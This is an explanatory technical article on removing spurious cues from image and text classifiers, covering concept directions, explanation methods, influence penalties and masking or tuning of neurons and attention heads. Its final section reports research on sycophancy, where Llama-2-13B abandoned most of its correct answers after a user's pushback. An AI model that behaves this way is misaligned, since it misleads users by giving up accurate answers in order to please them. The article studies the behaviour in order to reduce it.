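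Dreyer and colleagues measured the error in real networks by inserting the cue themselves. Their cues were brightness, hidden bits, and a timestamp pasted onto ordinary photographs. They recorded how adding the cue changed each image's activation, averaged these changes, and computed the cosine between the average and each estimated direction. In VGG-16, directions based on the correlation between activations and cue labels had a cosine above 0.9, while directions from four kinds of fitted regression or classifier, including logistic regression and support vector machines, stayed below 0.6. Two other networks gave similar results. Pahde and colleagues show that the correlation-based direction is the same as the difference of means when a cue is either present or absent.

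For all three inserted cues, the heatmaps for good and bad directions highlighted the cue about equally well, so looking at a direction's heatmap would not have revealed that it was bad. Alignment with individual images was lower than alignment with the average, partly because adding the cue sometimes changes very little, as when a black timestamp lands on a dark background.

Pahde and colleagues found the same pattern in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. The probes were better at separating images with and without the cue, but the difference of means aligned better with the true change. They also tested how the choice of direction affects TCAV's gradients, using a simple classifier built to ignore the concept. The gradient along the difference of means was correctly zero. The gradient along the probe's direction depended on the angle of the noise, so the measured effect of the concept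 was essentially arbitrary.

The benefit of using the difference of means instead of a probe varies between networks. When Pahde and colleagues penalised a timestamp's direction in VGG-16, the difference of means reduced the share of the network's attention on the timestamp, as measured by a heatmap method, from 62% to 26%, while the best probe reduced it only to 54%. In ResNet-18, the choice of method barely affected this share, and for brightness in X-rays, a logistic probe gave better accuracy than the difference of means (74% against 67%). Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may correlate with the brightness direction in that network.

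Fel and colleagues compared the directions on Waterbirds with background and label always matching. They kept the pretrained network fixed, trained only the readout, and used the same penalty at the same strength for each direction. The difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, and a logistic probe fitted on the same balanced images gave about 80%. Accuracy fell as random changes moved the direction further from the difference of means.

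They also tried a family of directions that contains both approaches. For a direction $v$, let $R^2(v)$ be the squared correlation between the coordinate along $v$ and the cue label, and let $V(v)$ be the variance of the activations along $v$. Each member of the family maximises

$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^{\gamma}$$

for some $\gamma \ge 0$. At $\gamma = 0$ only detection counts, which gives the least-squares probe. At $\gamma = 1$ the maximum is the difference of means, and for very large $\gamma$ it is the direction in which the activations vary most, whatever the cue. Worst-group accuracy was only 61% for a linear readout and 63% for a non-linear one at $\gamma = 0$. It rose quickly, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. Near $\gamma = 1.5$ the non-linear readout did about 1.5 points better than with the difference of means, so the difference of means isn't uniquely good. But it is easy to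 compute and needs no tuning.

Pahde and colleagues recommend the probe over the difference of means for deciding whether a concept is present in an image. The difference of means also assumes that the labelled images are balanced for everything else that matters and that the cue moves the activation in roughly the same direction each time.

### Cues that nobody has named

For a while, researchers hoped that explanation methods would expose unknown cues, because a heatmap might highlight an unexpected part of an image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They inserted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background into one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs, and trained networks on the result. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images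 that the network had assigned to other classes. They classed a network as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

They then applied four heatmap methods, TCAV, and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. Heatmaps and TCAV could find a visible cue when the researcher knew about it and checked for it, but both struggled with the blur even when the researcher knew to check. If nobody knew about the cue and the inspected images didn't contain it, none of the methods reliably distinguished the spurious networks from the normal ones.

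The heatmaps also gave false positives. On tagged dog photographs, their similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal networks. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. People who did not know about the possible cues gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 3 when shown any of the explanations and 4 when shown none. Among those who did know, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. These results concern image classifiers and methods published by 2018, so they don't show how well newer tools work. TCAV's advantage also depended on someone having put the right concept on its list.

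A natural response is to make the list very long. In *Discover and Cure* (2023), Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a bank of 224 concepts, such as "bed", "bamboo" and "stripes", and had an image generator draw 200 pictures of each. Their method, DISC, searches this bank during training:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and use its activations and predictions to split each class into clusters, for example indoor and outdoor cats.
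2. Combine one cluster from each class into an "environment", and repeat until every cluster has a place.
3. For each environment $j$, compute the gradient $M_j$ of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights.
4. For each concept $i$, with direction $v_i$, compute $M_j v_i$. This gives, for each class, how strongly the data in that environment push its weights along the concept.
5. Take the class $y$ most strongly associated with the concept and compute the variance across environments, $S_i = \mathrm{Var}_j\big[(M_j v_i)_y\big]$.

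A high $S_i$ means the concept is probably spurious. The idea is that a cat's shape helps to identify cats in every environment, whereas a bed helps only in some. DISC then mixes pictures of the flagged concepts into the other classes, so that those concepts no longer predict the label.

The search worked fairly well even when the bank lacked the right concept. On Waterbirds, the top concepts for landbirds were bamboo, forests and flowerpot. After Wu and colleagues deleted "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank, the top concepts became canopy, ground and plant, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. On a set of cats and dogs with different typical surroundings, deleting "sofa" and "bed" lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

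In the main comparison, DISC's worst-group accuracy on the cats and dogs was 73.5%, against 66.0% for the best alternative and 62.1% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds it reached 88.7%, slightly below group DRO's 90.6%, but there it also used group labels to give the small groups extra weight. Its largest gain was on skin lesions, where it had a 55.1% chance of ranking a random melanoma above a random benign lesion, against 45.5% for the best alternative, though this is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

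DISC finds each concept's direction with a fitted classifier, so the direction may be off in the way described above. It also can't work if the cue accompanies the class in every training image, because the cue is then as stable across environments as the core feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which DISC shares with the remedies that need counterexamples.

### The chest-drain experiment

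In that case the judgement has to come from outside the data. Fel and colleagues tried to get it from a language model, using X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. Such a classifier would be useless for patients who haven't been treated yet.

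The training set came from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. It contained 576 patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. The validation and test sets had 100 patients each, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain status. The classifier was a linear readout on RAD-DINO, a pretrained network for X-rays that stayed fixed.

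To find candidate cues, Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's output. They kept the 120 features that best separated the patients with pneumothorax from those without. For each one, a language model (Claude Opus 5.5) looked at the five training X-rays on which the feature was most active, with the active regions highlighted, and gave a score from 0 to 10. It had no access to drain labels. The researchers used two different prompts:

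- The "tube" prompt explained that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and asked whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. 24 features scored at least 8.
- The "spurious" prompt asked whether the feature marked something that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax. It didn't mention drains, though it did give medical devices as one example of such a cue. 38 features scored at least 8, and 18 of them were also among the 24 from the tube prompt.

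Both prompts picked out drains in various positions. The spurious prompt also found electrode leads, text printed on the image, and image borders.

Fel and colleagues used the selected features only to detect the cue, and computed its direction from 600 further X-rays scored with those features. They treated the top-scoring 40% as having the cue and the bottom 40% as lacking it, and dropped the rest. They did this separately for patients with and without pneumothorax, so that the effect of the disease itself would largely cancel out. This gave 240 pairs, and the average difference within pairs was the main direction. Because drains vary in side, position and course, they added up to seven more directions to capture how the pairs differed from one another. The resulting eight-dimensional space contained almost all of the direction computed from real drain labels. The projection of that unit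 vector onto the space had a length of 0.98 for either prompt.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after ordinary training on the confounded data and 56.0% when the same readout was trained on balanced data. With the single direction from real drain labels, influence penalties closed most of this gap, as did methods that remove the direction from the activations. With the larger sets of directions from the language model's choices, several penalties matched or exceeded 56.0%, including those based on the gradient and on gradient × input. The spurious prompt worked about as well as the tube prompt.

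These results are promising, but the claim to beat balanced training is weak. Each group has 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and the standard error of that accuracy is about ten points. The comparison with real drain labels is also uneven, because it sets several directions against a single one. When Fel and colleagues built eight directions from the labelled pairs, those also did better than a single direction, so some of the advantage comes from the number of directions rather than from the language model.

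The procedure also relied partly on drain labels, because the researchers had used them to choose the 600 X-rays, with 150 for each combination of disease and drain. If the pool had been as confounded as the training set, every patient with pneumothorax would have had a drain, and no pair within that group could have differed in whether a drain was present. The language model can replace the person who names the cue and labels the images, but the method still needs some images in which the cue or the disease is present without the other.

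## How does an influence score become a penalty in training?

Once researchers have a direction $v$ for the cue, they can add the influence score along it to the training loss. With the gradient measure, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples. The square matters. Without it, training could keep lowering the loss by making the influence more and more negative, until a water background counted strongly against "waterbird".

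### One training step

For each batch of images, training does the following:

1. Run the network forward to get the activation $z$ at the chosen layer, the score $s$ and the task loss.
2. Run backward from the score to the chosen layer. This gives $\nabla s(z)$, one slope for each number in the activation.
3. Take the inner product of this gradient with $v$, which leaves one number per image.
4. Square that number, average it over the batch, multiply by $\lambda$ and add the result to the task loss.
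5. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

Step 5 uses double backpropagation. Step 2 computes the slope of the score with respect to the activation while the weights stay fixed. Reducing that slope in training also requires computing how it changes with the weights.

A readout with a single hidden unit shows the whole calculation. Let

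$$s = u\,\max(0,\; p\,b + q\,g),$$

where $b$ and $g$ are the bird and background coordinates of the toy model, and start from $u = 2$ and $p = q = 0.5$. For a waterbird on water, $b = g = 1$, so the score is 2. The slope along the background is $uq = 1$, and the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is $u^2q^2 = 1$. Its derivatives are $2u^2q = 4$ with respect to $q$, $2uq^2 = 1$ with respect to $u$, and 0 with respect to $p$. The task loss here is the usual logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-s})$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the derivatives are:

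| Weight | Task loss | Penalty × 0.1 | Total | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (bird) | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | rises |
| $q$ | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.16 | falls |
| $u$ (output) | −0.12 | +0.10 | −0.02 | rises slightly |

The task loss pushes the bird and background weights up equally because the two features agree in this image, so only the penalty treats them differently. The penalty also pushes down the output weight $u$, which would weaken the effect of both features, but here the task loss slightly outweighs that push.

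A direction describes how one layer's activations change with the cue, so it can become outdated if earlier layers keep training. Dreyer and colleagues therefore take a network that has already learned the cue, freeze every layer up to and including the penalised one, and fine-tune the rest for ten epochs (passes through the training data). However, the frozen layers can't learn a better representation of the core feature. The alternative is to train the whole network and recompute the direction regularly, because the cue's direction can change during training and the penalty would then miss it.

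The extra training time depends on how far back step 2 has to go. On VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues measured an increase of about 20% for a penalty at the last convolutional layer. A penalty on the input pixels, which needs a backward pass through the entire network, added about 73%. These are averages over four datasets, and the increase at the convolutional layer ranged from 2% to 67%.

The difference was much larger on EfficientNet-B0, where the pixel penalty made training take 4 to 13 times as long. On skin lesions, one epoch took 105 seconds with ordinary training, 108 with the penalty at the last convolutional layer and 1,383 with the pixel penalty. Most of the increase came from step 5, because the software has to differentiate through a much larger record of computations.

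### The linear case

In a linear model we can solve for the weights that training would eventually reach. Suppose the model predicts a label $y$ from a core feature $x_c$ and a cue $x_u$, all with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two features, $a$ the covariance of the core feature with the label, and $b$ that of the cue (no longer the bird coordinate). The gradient along the cue is simply its weight $w_u$, so training minimises

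$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w_c x_c - w_u x_u)^2\big] + \lambda w_u^2.$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to both weights to zero gives

$$w_c + \rho\, w_u = a, \qquad \rho\, w_c + (1 + \lambda)\, w_u = b.$$

The first equation gives $w_c = a - \rho w_u$. Substituting this into the second gives

$$w_u = \frac{b - \rho a}{1 - \rho^2 + \lambda}.$$

The numerator is the part of the cue's covariance with the label that remains after accounting for the core feature. The penalty increases the denominator but not the numerator, so the cue's weight shrinks towards zero without reaching it at any finite $\lambda$. As it shrinks, the core feature takes over the part of the prediction that the two features share.

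For example, take $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, so the cue predicts the label better than the core feature. The table gives the weights, along with the mean squared error on data like the training data and on new data where the cue's sign is reversed. Always predicting the average label would give an error of 1.

| $\lambda$ | Cue weight | Core weight | Error, same kind of data | Error, cue reversed |
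|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 2.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Without a penalty, the model does worse on the reversed data than a constant guess would. The penalty fixes this but increases the error on familiar data, because the cue, like the surgeon's ink, carries information about the label that the core feature lacks.

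When the cue and the core feature always agree, as in the toy model, $\rho = 1$ and $a = b$. The formula then gives $w_u = 0$ for any positive $\lambda$, and the model loses no accuracy. In practice, the penalty's strength $\lambda$ still matters, because training stops after a limited number of steps and researchers have only an estimate of the cue's direction.

This works because the penalty applies to one chosen weight. Ordinary ridge regression penalises the squares of all the weights, so with $\rho = 1$ it would split the weight equally between the two features. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) compares a uniform penalty on input gradients to ridge regression on a network's local linear approximations. This penalty can make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, but it contains no information about which feature is the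 cue.

### Penalties on pixels

Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced the uniform version in 1992 under the name "double backpropagation". They penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to every input in order to improve accuracy on new data. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed this into a way of telling a network which inputs to ignore. Their penalty is

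$$\lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

where $x_{nd}$ is pixel $d$ of image $n$ and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where a person has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. They also considered requiring large gradients on the relevant pixels, but nobody knows in advance how large those should be. A confident model can have small gradients even on the features it uses.

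Their main image test was *Decoy MNIST*, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. In training, the shade of the square depended on the digit, while in testing it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the images had no squares, the same type of network got 96% of the test images right. Penalizing the influence of the squares' pixels raised test accuracy to about that level.

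The method can work with few masks. Ross and colleagues also made tiny images that a classifier could sort by either of two rules, one using the corner pixels and the other using three pixels in the top row. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule. When they penalised the influence of the corner pixels, the network learned the top-row rule instead. They needed masks on about 5% of the training images, or on only 50 images if every training batch included some of them.

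People usually choose the $\lambda$ with the best accuracy on validation data, but this can fail if those data contain the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the task loss are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much stronger penalty, the task loss becomes negligible by comparison, and the model does no better than guessing. Ross notes that a strong penalty also failed in a small two-dimensional example, where the network reshaped its output so that the gradient was zero in certain regions, usually near the edges of the training data.

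Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for cues that nobody has identified. They train a model, mark the inputs with the largest gradients in each example, and train again with a penalty on the gradients of those inputs. Repeating this produces a series of models that use different features. The procedure doesn't distinguish spurious cues from core features, so an expert has to choose among the models. On Decoy MNIST, one round restored normal accuracy without human-made masks, although the last model in the series had partly gone back to using the squares.

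### Penalties from the forward pass

Pixel gradients work poorly for cues that share pixels with the core feature. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Interpretations are Useful* by giving each handwritten digit its own colour in training and inverting the colours in testing. A digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a mask that covers one also covers the other.

*Contextual decomposition explanation penalisation* (CDEP) uses a different measure of influence. It splits each layer's output into a sum, $\beta + \gamma$, where $\beta$ is the contribution of a chosen group of input features and $\gamma$ is everything else. In the toy model with a linear readout, the background's $\beta$ is $w_g g$, the same as its deletion effect. The penalty is the absolute difference between the final layer's $\beta$ and a target, usually zero. The network computes $\beta$ during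 the forward pass, so training needs only one ordinary backward pass.

In the coloured digits, a single pixel reveals the colour but not the shape. Rieger and colleagues therefore used CDEP to penalise the contributions of single pixels, but not those of combinations of pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, whereas the pixel-gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Guessing would give 10%, so CDEP did move the network towards using shape, but it did not recover most of the accuracy lost by relying on colour.

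The method also works on text. Rieger and colleagues altered film reviews so that "she" appeared only in positive training sentences and "he" only in negative ones. These pronouns occurred in about 2% of the data. On test sentences with the pronouns, accuracy was 64.2% after ordinary training and 78.0% with the penalty.

The gain was smaller for a spurious cue in real medical images. In a collection of skin lesion images, about half of the benign ones showed a coloured patch, while none of the malignant ones did. Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by their colour and penalised their contribution. On images without patches, the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.59, so the penalty improved little on that simpler remedy. The pixel-gradient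 penalty scored 0.46, but this comparison doesn't show much because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and try few settings for it.

The penalty can also train a model toward a nonzero influence score. In a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Rieger and colleagues trained for *more* reliance on race, because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, this lowered the share labelled high-risk from 47% to 39%, while hiding race from the model lowered it only to 44%. Making a model ignore a sensitive feature is therefore not always the best way to reduce a disparity related to that feature.

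In Rieger and colleagues' measurements on Decoy MNIST, an epoch took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with the pixel-gradient penalty and 4.7 with neither. CDEP also used the most memory, although they present it as faster and lighter on memory than gradient penalties. According to the paper, the savings appear when the early layers are frozen, since CDEP then doesn't need gradients for those layers.

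### Penalties on a direction

To use either pixel gradients or CDEP, someone has to specify the cue in terms of input features. Ross recognised this as a major limitation, because people often can't express an abstract concept that way. Dreyer and colleagues avoid it by penalising the gradient along a direction inside the network. Their method, *RR-ClArC* ("right reason class artifact compensation"), can handle cues with no fixed place in the image, such as the brightness of the hand X-rays.

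It also allows a correction to apply to one class only. A classifier with $K$ classes has $K$ scores, $s_1, \dots, s_K$, and the penalty is

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} m_i\, \langle \nabla s_i(z), v\rangle\Big)^2,$$

where the researcher chooses the numbers $m_i$. Setting $m_i = 1$ for one class and 0 for the others penalises the cue's influence on that class alone.

Dreyer and colleagues tested this by pasting a timestamp onto half of the training photographs of tench, a kind of fish. Timestamps are irrelevant to identifying tench, but similar features are useful for recognising digital clocks, scoreboards and websites. They compared methods on the 20 classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp. In VGG-16, accuracy on these related classes stayed about the same when the penalty applied only to "tench", but fell when it applied to all classes. It also fell with two older methods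 that add or remove the timestamp direction in the activations, because these methods change the input to every class score.

If the cue should not affect any class, the obvious choice is to set every $m_i$ to 1, but then opposite effects can cancel. Suppose the slope along the cue is $+2$ for one class and $-2$ for another. The sum is zero, and so is the penalty, although the cue strongly affects both scores. Dreyer and colleagues instead choose each $m_i$ at random as $+1$ or $-1$ for every image. Products of different signs average to zero, so the expected penalty is

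$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \langle \nabla s_i(z), v\rangle^2,$$

which is 8 in this example. The random signs improved the results slightly. Penalising the scores themselves was also more reliable than penalising log probabilities as in the earlier pixel method. Log probabilities worked well for brightness but failed to remove the influence of the timestamp.

The best penalty strength, $\lambda$, varies enormously between networks because their gradients have very different sizes. For brightness in X-rays, it was $10^8$ in VGG-16 and $5 \times 10^{11}$ in EfficientNet-B0. As $\lambda$ increased, accuracy on images with the cue rose and then fell. Dreyer and colleagues expect the fall when the direction is slightly wrong or overlaps with useful features. With well-chosen strengths, RR-ClArC matched or beat the other methods on images with the cue in almost every test, usually with little loss of accuracy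 on clean images.

### Waterbirds without counterexamples

The training sets in these experiments included some images in which the cue and the class disagreed, or at least some images of the affected class without the cue. Fel and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds that has no such images, because every training bird appears on the background that matches its class.

They fine-tuned all of DINOv2 together with a small three-layer readout. Every 100 training steps, they recomputed the background direction from the 64 birds shown on both backgrounds. The test set had 256 other birds, half from each class, each shown on both backgrounds. All results are averages over three training runs.

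Without a penalty, worst-group accuracy was 51.6% rather than zero, so the network was already using the bird to some extent. Penalties at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the measure of influence. The best penalties did about as well as training on balanced data. Each test group has only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points at high accuracies. The improvement over ordinary training is far larger than that, but some of the differences between penalties may be noise.

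The penalties also worked at an intermediate layer, the network's ninth block, though less well. Worst-group accuracy there ranged from 85.9% with gradient × input to 93.8% with swaps. All the penalties did better than methods that remove the background direction from the activations at that layer. Penalising influence is harder at an earlier layer because several non-linear blocks lie between it and the output. This may be why swaps did best, since they test the large changes in the cue that occur between real images, but the experiment didn't isolate the reason.

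When Fel and colleagues kept DINOv2 frozen and trained only the readout, the choice of measure made little difference. The formulas for affine readouts predict this, and the results with a non-linear readout were similar.

They also generated images that strongly activated the "landbird" and "waterbird" outputs. These images contained branches and water for the untreated network, and birds after training with a penalty. Heatmaps for waterbirds on land also shifted from the background to the bird. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest treating such pictures with caution, so the accuracy on mismatched backgrounds is stronger evidence.

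Waterbirds is a favourable case for a penalty, because the researchers knew the cue and could compute its direction from clean pairs of images.

### Rules that depend on the image

A feature may be worth using in some images but not in others. Fel and colleagues gave a classifier for English springers, a breed of dog, the rule "rely on the tongue when it is visible, otherwise on the ears". A penalty that applies equally to every image can't enforce this rule, because it would discourage relying on the ears in every image or in none.

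Their solution is to switch each penalty on only in a certain context:

$$\omega = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \mathbb{1}(z_k > 0)\;\nu(z, v_k)^2\Big].$$

Here $z_k$ measures how active the feature for context $k$ is, and $\mathbb{1}(z_k > 0)$ is 1 if that feature is active and 0 otherwise. The vector $v_k$ is the direction of what the model should ignore in that context, and $\nu$ is any of the influence measures. For example, if $z_k$ is a feature for a visible tongue and $v_k$ is the direction for ears, the penalty applies only to photographs that show the tongue, where it discourages the model from relying on the ears.

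Fel and colleagues took the contexts and the directions from a sparse autoencoder with 300 features, trained on the ninth layer of DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. They trained readouts on the frozen network. Heatmaps of the original readout's "English springer" score spread over the dog's head. With the conditional rule, the heatmaps concentrated on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears when it wasn't. The researchers confirmed this by masking parts of the photographs. Masking is better evidence than the heatmaps because it tests what the score depends on.

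Unlike a pixel penalty, the rule did not require anyone to mark tongues or ears in the training images. But it depends on accurate features. If the tongue feature fails to activate on a photograph that shows a tongue, training applies the wrong part of the rule. Freezing the network keeps these features fixed during training. If the network were still learning, the features could change, and researchers would have to update them along with the directions.

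## Can training be aimed at the attention heads or neurons that carry the cue?

With an influence penalty, researchers choose which effect to reduce, and training can change any weight that isn't frozen. They can also choose which weights to change. To do this, they rank the model's attention heads or neurons by how strongly each one contributes to the answer that the cue favours, usually by patching. They then intervene only on the top of the ranking, in one of two ways:

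- *Masking* sets the output of these components to zero or to an average. It edits a trained model and involves no further training.
- A *restricted update* trains the model further but lets only the weights of these components change.

Neither masking nor a restricted update includes the influence score in the loss. Masking uses the score once, to decide which components to remove. A restricted update uses it to decide which weights can change, but trains them with an ordinary loss on a set of examples, so training lowers the score only if doing so reduces that loss. Both approaches assume that the cue's effect passes through a few components and that these components do little else.

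### Word overlap between sentences

*Identifying and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Natural Language Understanding* (Sae Lim, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches on BERT-base, a small language model. In the paper's main task, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Models trained on this task tend to answer "implies" whenever the sentences share many words. Such a model would wrongly answer "implies" for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog".

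Word overlap is hard to change in a text without changing other things, so the researchers changed it inside the model. They averaged each neuron's activation over 115 sentence pairs with very high overlap, balanced by label so the average wouldn't favour one answer. Then they patched this average into ordinary runs to measure each neuron's indirect effect. The neurons with the largest effects were mostly in the last two layers.

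Masking set the top 700 of the model's 82,944 neurons to zero and scaled up the rest to compensate. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, a test set similar to the training data, and on HANS, where word overlap is misleading in half of the pairs and random guessing would score 50%.

| Neurons masked | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.6% | 59.4% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 61.4% |
| 700 | 80.9% | 64.1% |
| 1,500 | 76.6% | 65.5% |
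| 2,500 | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| 10,000 | 43.1% | 50.7% |

Masking 700 random neurons left HANS accuracy at 59.3%, so the ranking found neurons that matter for the cue. But the benefit is limited because masking more than about 1,500 neurons damages the model faster than it removes the cue.

Their restricted update, *gradient unlearning*, changes only the weights that feed the same 700 neurons. It takes examples that a simple cue-based model gets right and BERT gets wrong, and updates the weights to *increase* BERT's loss on these examples, which pushes BERT further from the answers that the cue favours. HANS accuracy rose to 62.4%, and MNLI accuracy fell to 81.7%, a smaller drop than with masking. Both methods also improved models already trained with other remedies for the same cue.

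The gains on HANS come partly from the model answering "implies" less often. Among pairs with the same words in a different arrangement, masking raised accuracy from 42.6% to 59.6% where the first sentence does not imply the second, but lowered it from 95.0% to 85.5% where it does. The masked model also still relied heavily on overlap, since accuracy rose only from 7.6% to 18.8% when the second sentence was an unbroken piece of the first but did not follow from it.

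Results on the other two tasks were mixed. For paraphrase recognition, masking raised the F1 score on a misleading test set from 31.9 to 39.1. For checking claims against evidence, neither method helped the ordinarily trained model. Sae Lim and colleagues suspect that examples of the cue were harder to identify in that task, which would make the ranking less accurate.

### Actor names in film reviews

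In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted the cue themselves so they could trace it more precisely. They trained GPT-2 to classify short excerpts of film reviews as positive or negative. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. With these names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by an average of 33 points on reviews where the name was associated with the wrong label. At 1%, the model misclassified nearly all such reviews.

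To locate the shortcut, they took positive reviews containing the "negative" actor and made copies with a random name instead. They then used *path patching*, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activation reaches only chosen later parts of the model:

1. They patched each component's activation from the random-name run, letting it affect the output only directly. The largest effect came from one attention head in the last layer, followed by two heads in the layer before. No MLP block had a notable direct effect.
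2. They patched the earlier components again, this time letting the change reach the output only through those heads. The first MLP block mattered most.

They propose that early MLP blocks retrieve information about the actor at the name's position, and that the late heads then carry it to the final position as evidence for a label. To test this, they patched the whole pathway from the "negative" actor into reviews with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so a substantial part of the effect travelled through other components.

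Switching off the heads that pushed most strongly towards either label reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by contradictory actor names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. Most of the remaining drop was in negative reviews with the "positive" actor, where accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 73.1% with the original names.

This is the clearest success for masking among these experiments, but a planted name is an easy shortcut to target. When the names were rarer in training, their effect spread over more components. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that components become dedicated to a shortcut only when it is common enough. At the lowest frequencies, the names hardly changed accuracy, so there may have been little shortcut to locate.

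### Background heads in image models

For image models, Maliha and Hougen, in *CIGMA* (2026), score each attention head by how much it contributes to the effect of the background. Let $q_i$ be the model's predicted class probabilities for image $i$, and $q_{i,-\mathrm{bg}}$ its predictions after the image's average colour has replaced the background. The influence of the background is

$$B_i = \mathrm{JS}(q_i,\, q_{i,-\mathrm{bg}}),$$

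where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. To score head $h$, they set it to zero, recompute the influence as $B_i^{(-h)}$, and average the reduction over $N$ images:

$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(B_i - B_i^{(-h)}\big).$$

A head scores highly if removing it makes the background matter less. Maliha and Hougen removed the 16 highest-scoring heads from InternVL2-26B, a large model that takes images and text, and did no further training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68.9% to 86.2%, and average accuracy rose from 87.4% to 91.8%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.4% to 84.7%.

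However, the method finds the "foreground" by searching for a small, smooth region that preserves the model's prediction. Nothing in this search identifies the bird. If the model recognises a waterbird by the water, the search could select the water as the foreground, and the score would then count the bird as background. The result on faces raises a similar doubt, because the usual cue in that dataset is gender, which is visible mainly in the person rather than the background.

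The effects on accuracy are also puzzling. *CIGMA* reports that removing all 16 heads raised accuracy by 7.6 to 24.8 points in the main experiments. But removing only the eight in the middle layers lowered it by 0.8 points on average, and removing only the early or only the late ones also lowered it slightly. These results are consistent only if the heads interact strongly, in which case scoring them one at a time is a poor way to choose which ones to remove together.

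### Training only the selected components

Researchers have used restricted updates mainly against sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2-13B apologised almost every time and abandoned 81% of its correct answers. The researchers then patched in activations from a prompt in which the user agreed, and found that about 4% of the attention heads notably affected whether the model apologised.

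Replacing these heads' outputs with averages cut the apology rate from 100% to 18%, but accuracy after the challenge rose only from 30% to 44%. So the researchers also tried *pinpoint tuning*, which trains only the top 64 heads. In the training dialogues, the model kept its correct answers and corrected its wrong ones. The table compares pinpoint tuning with other training methods. LoRA is a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

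| Llama-2-13B | Did not apologise | Kept correct answers | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| All weights | 61.6% | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| Top 64 heads | 71.9% | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads | 60.1% | 74.1% | – |
| LoRA | 70.0% | 79.7% | 37.9% |

Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy more than training all the weights did, and it avoided the loss in maths ability that full training caused. But tuning 64 random heads achieved about four-fifths of pinpoint tuning's gain in keeping correct answers, so most of that gain came from the training dialogues rather than the choice of heads. LoRA also preserved the model's maths ability without ranking any heads. Ranking the heads seems to add a moderate benefit to what small updates already achieve.

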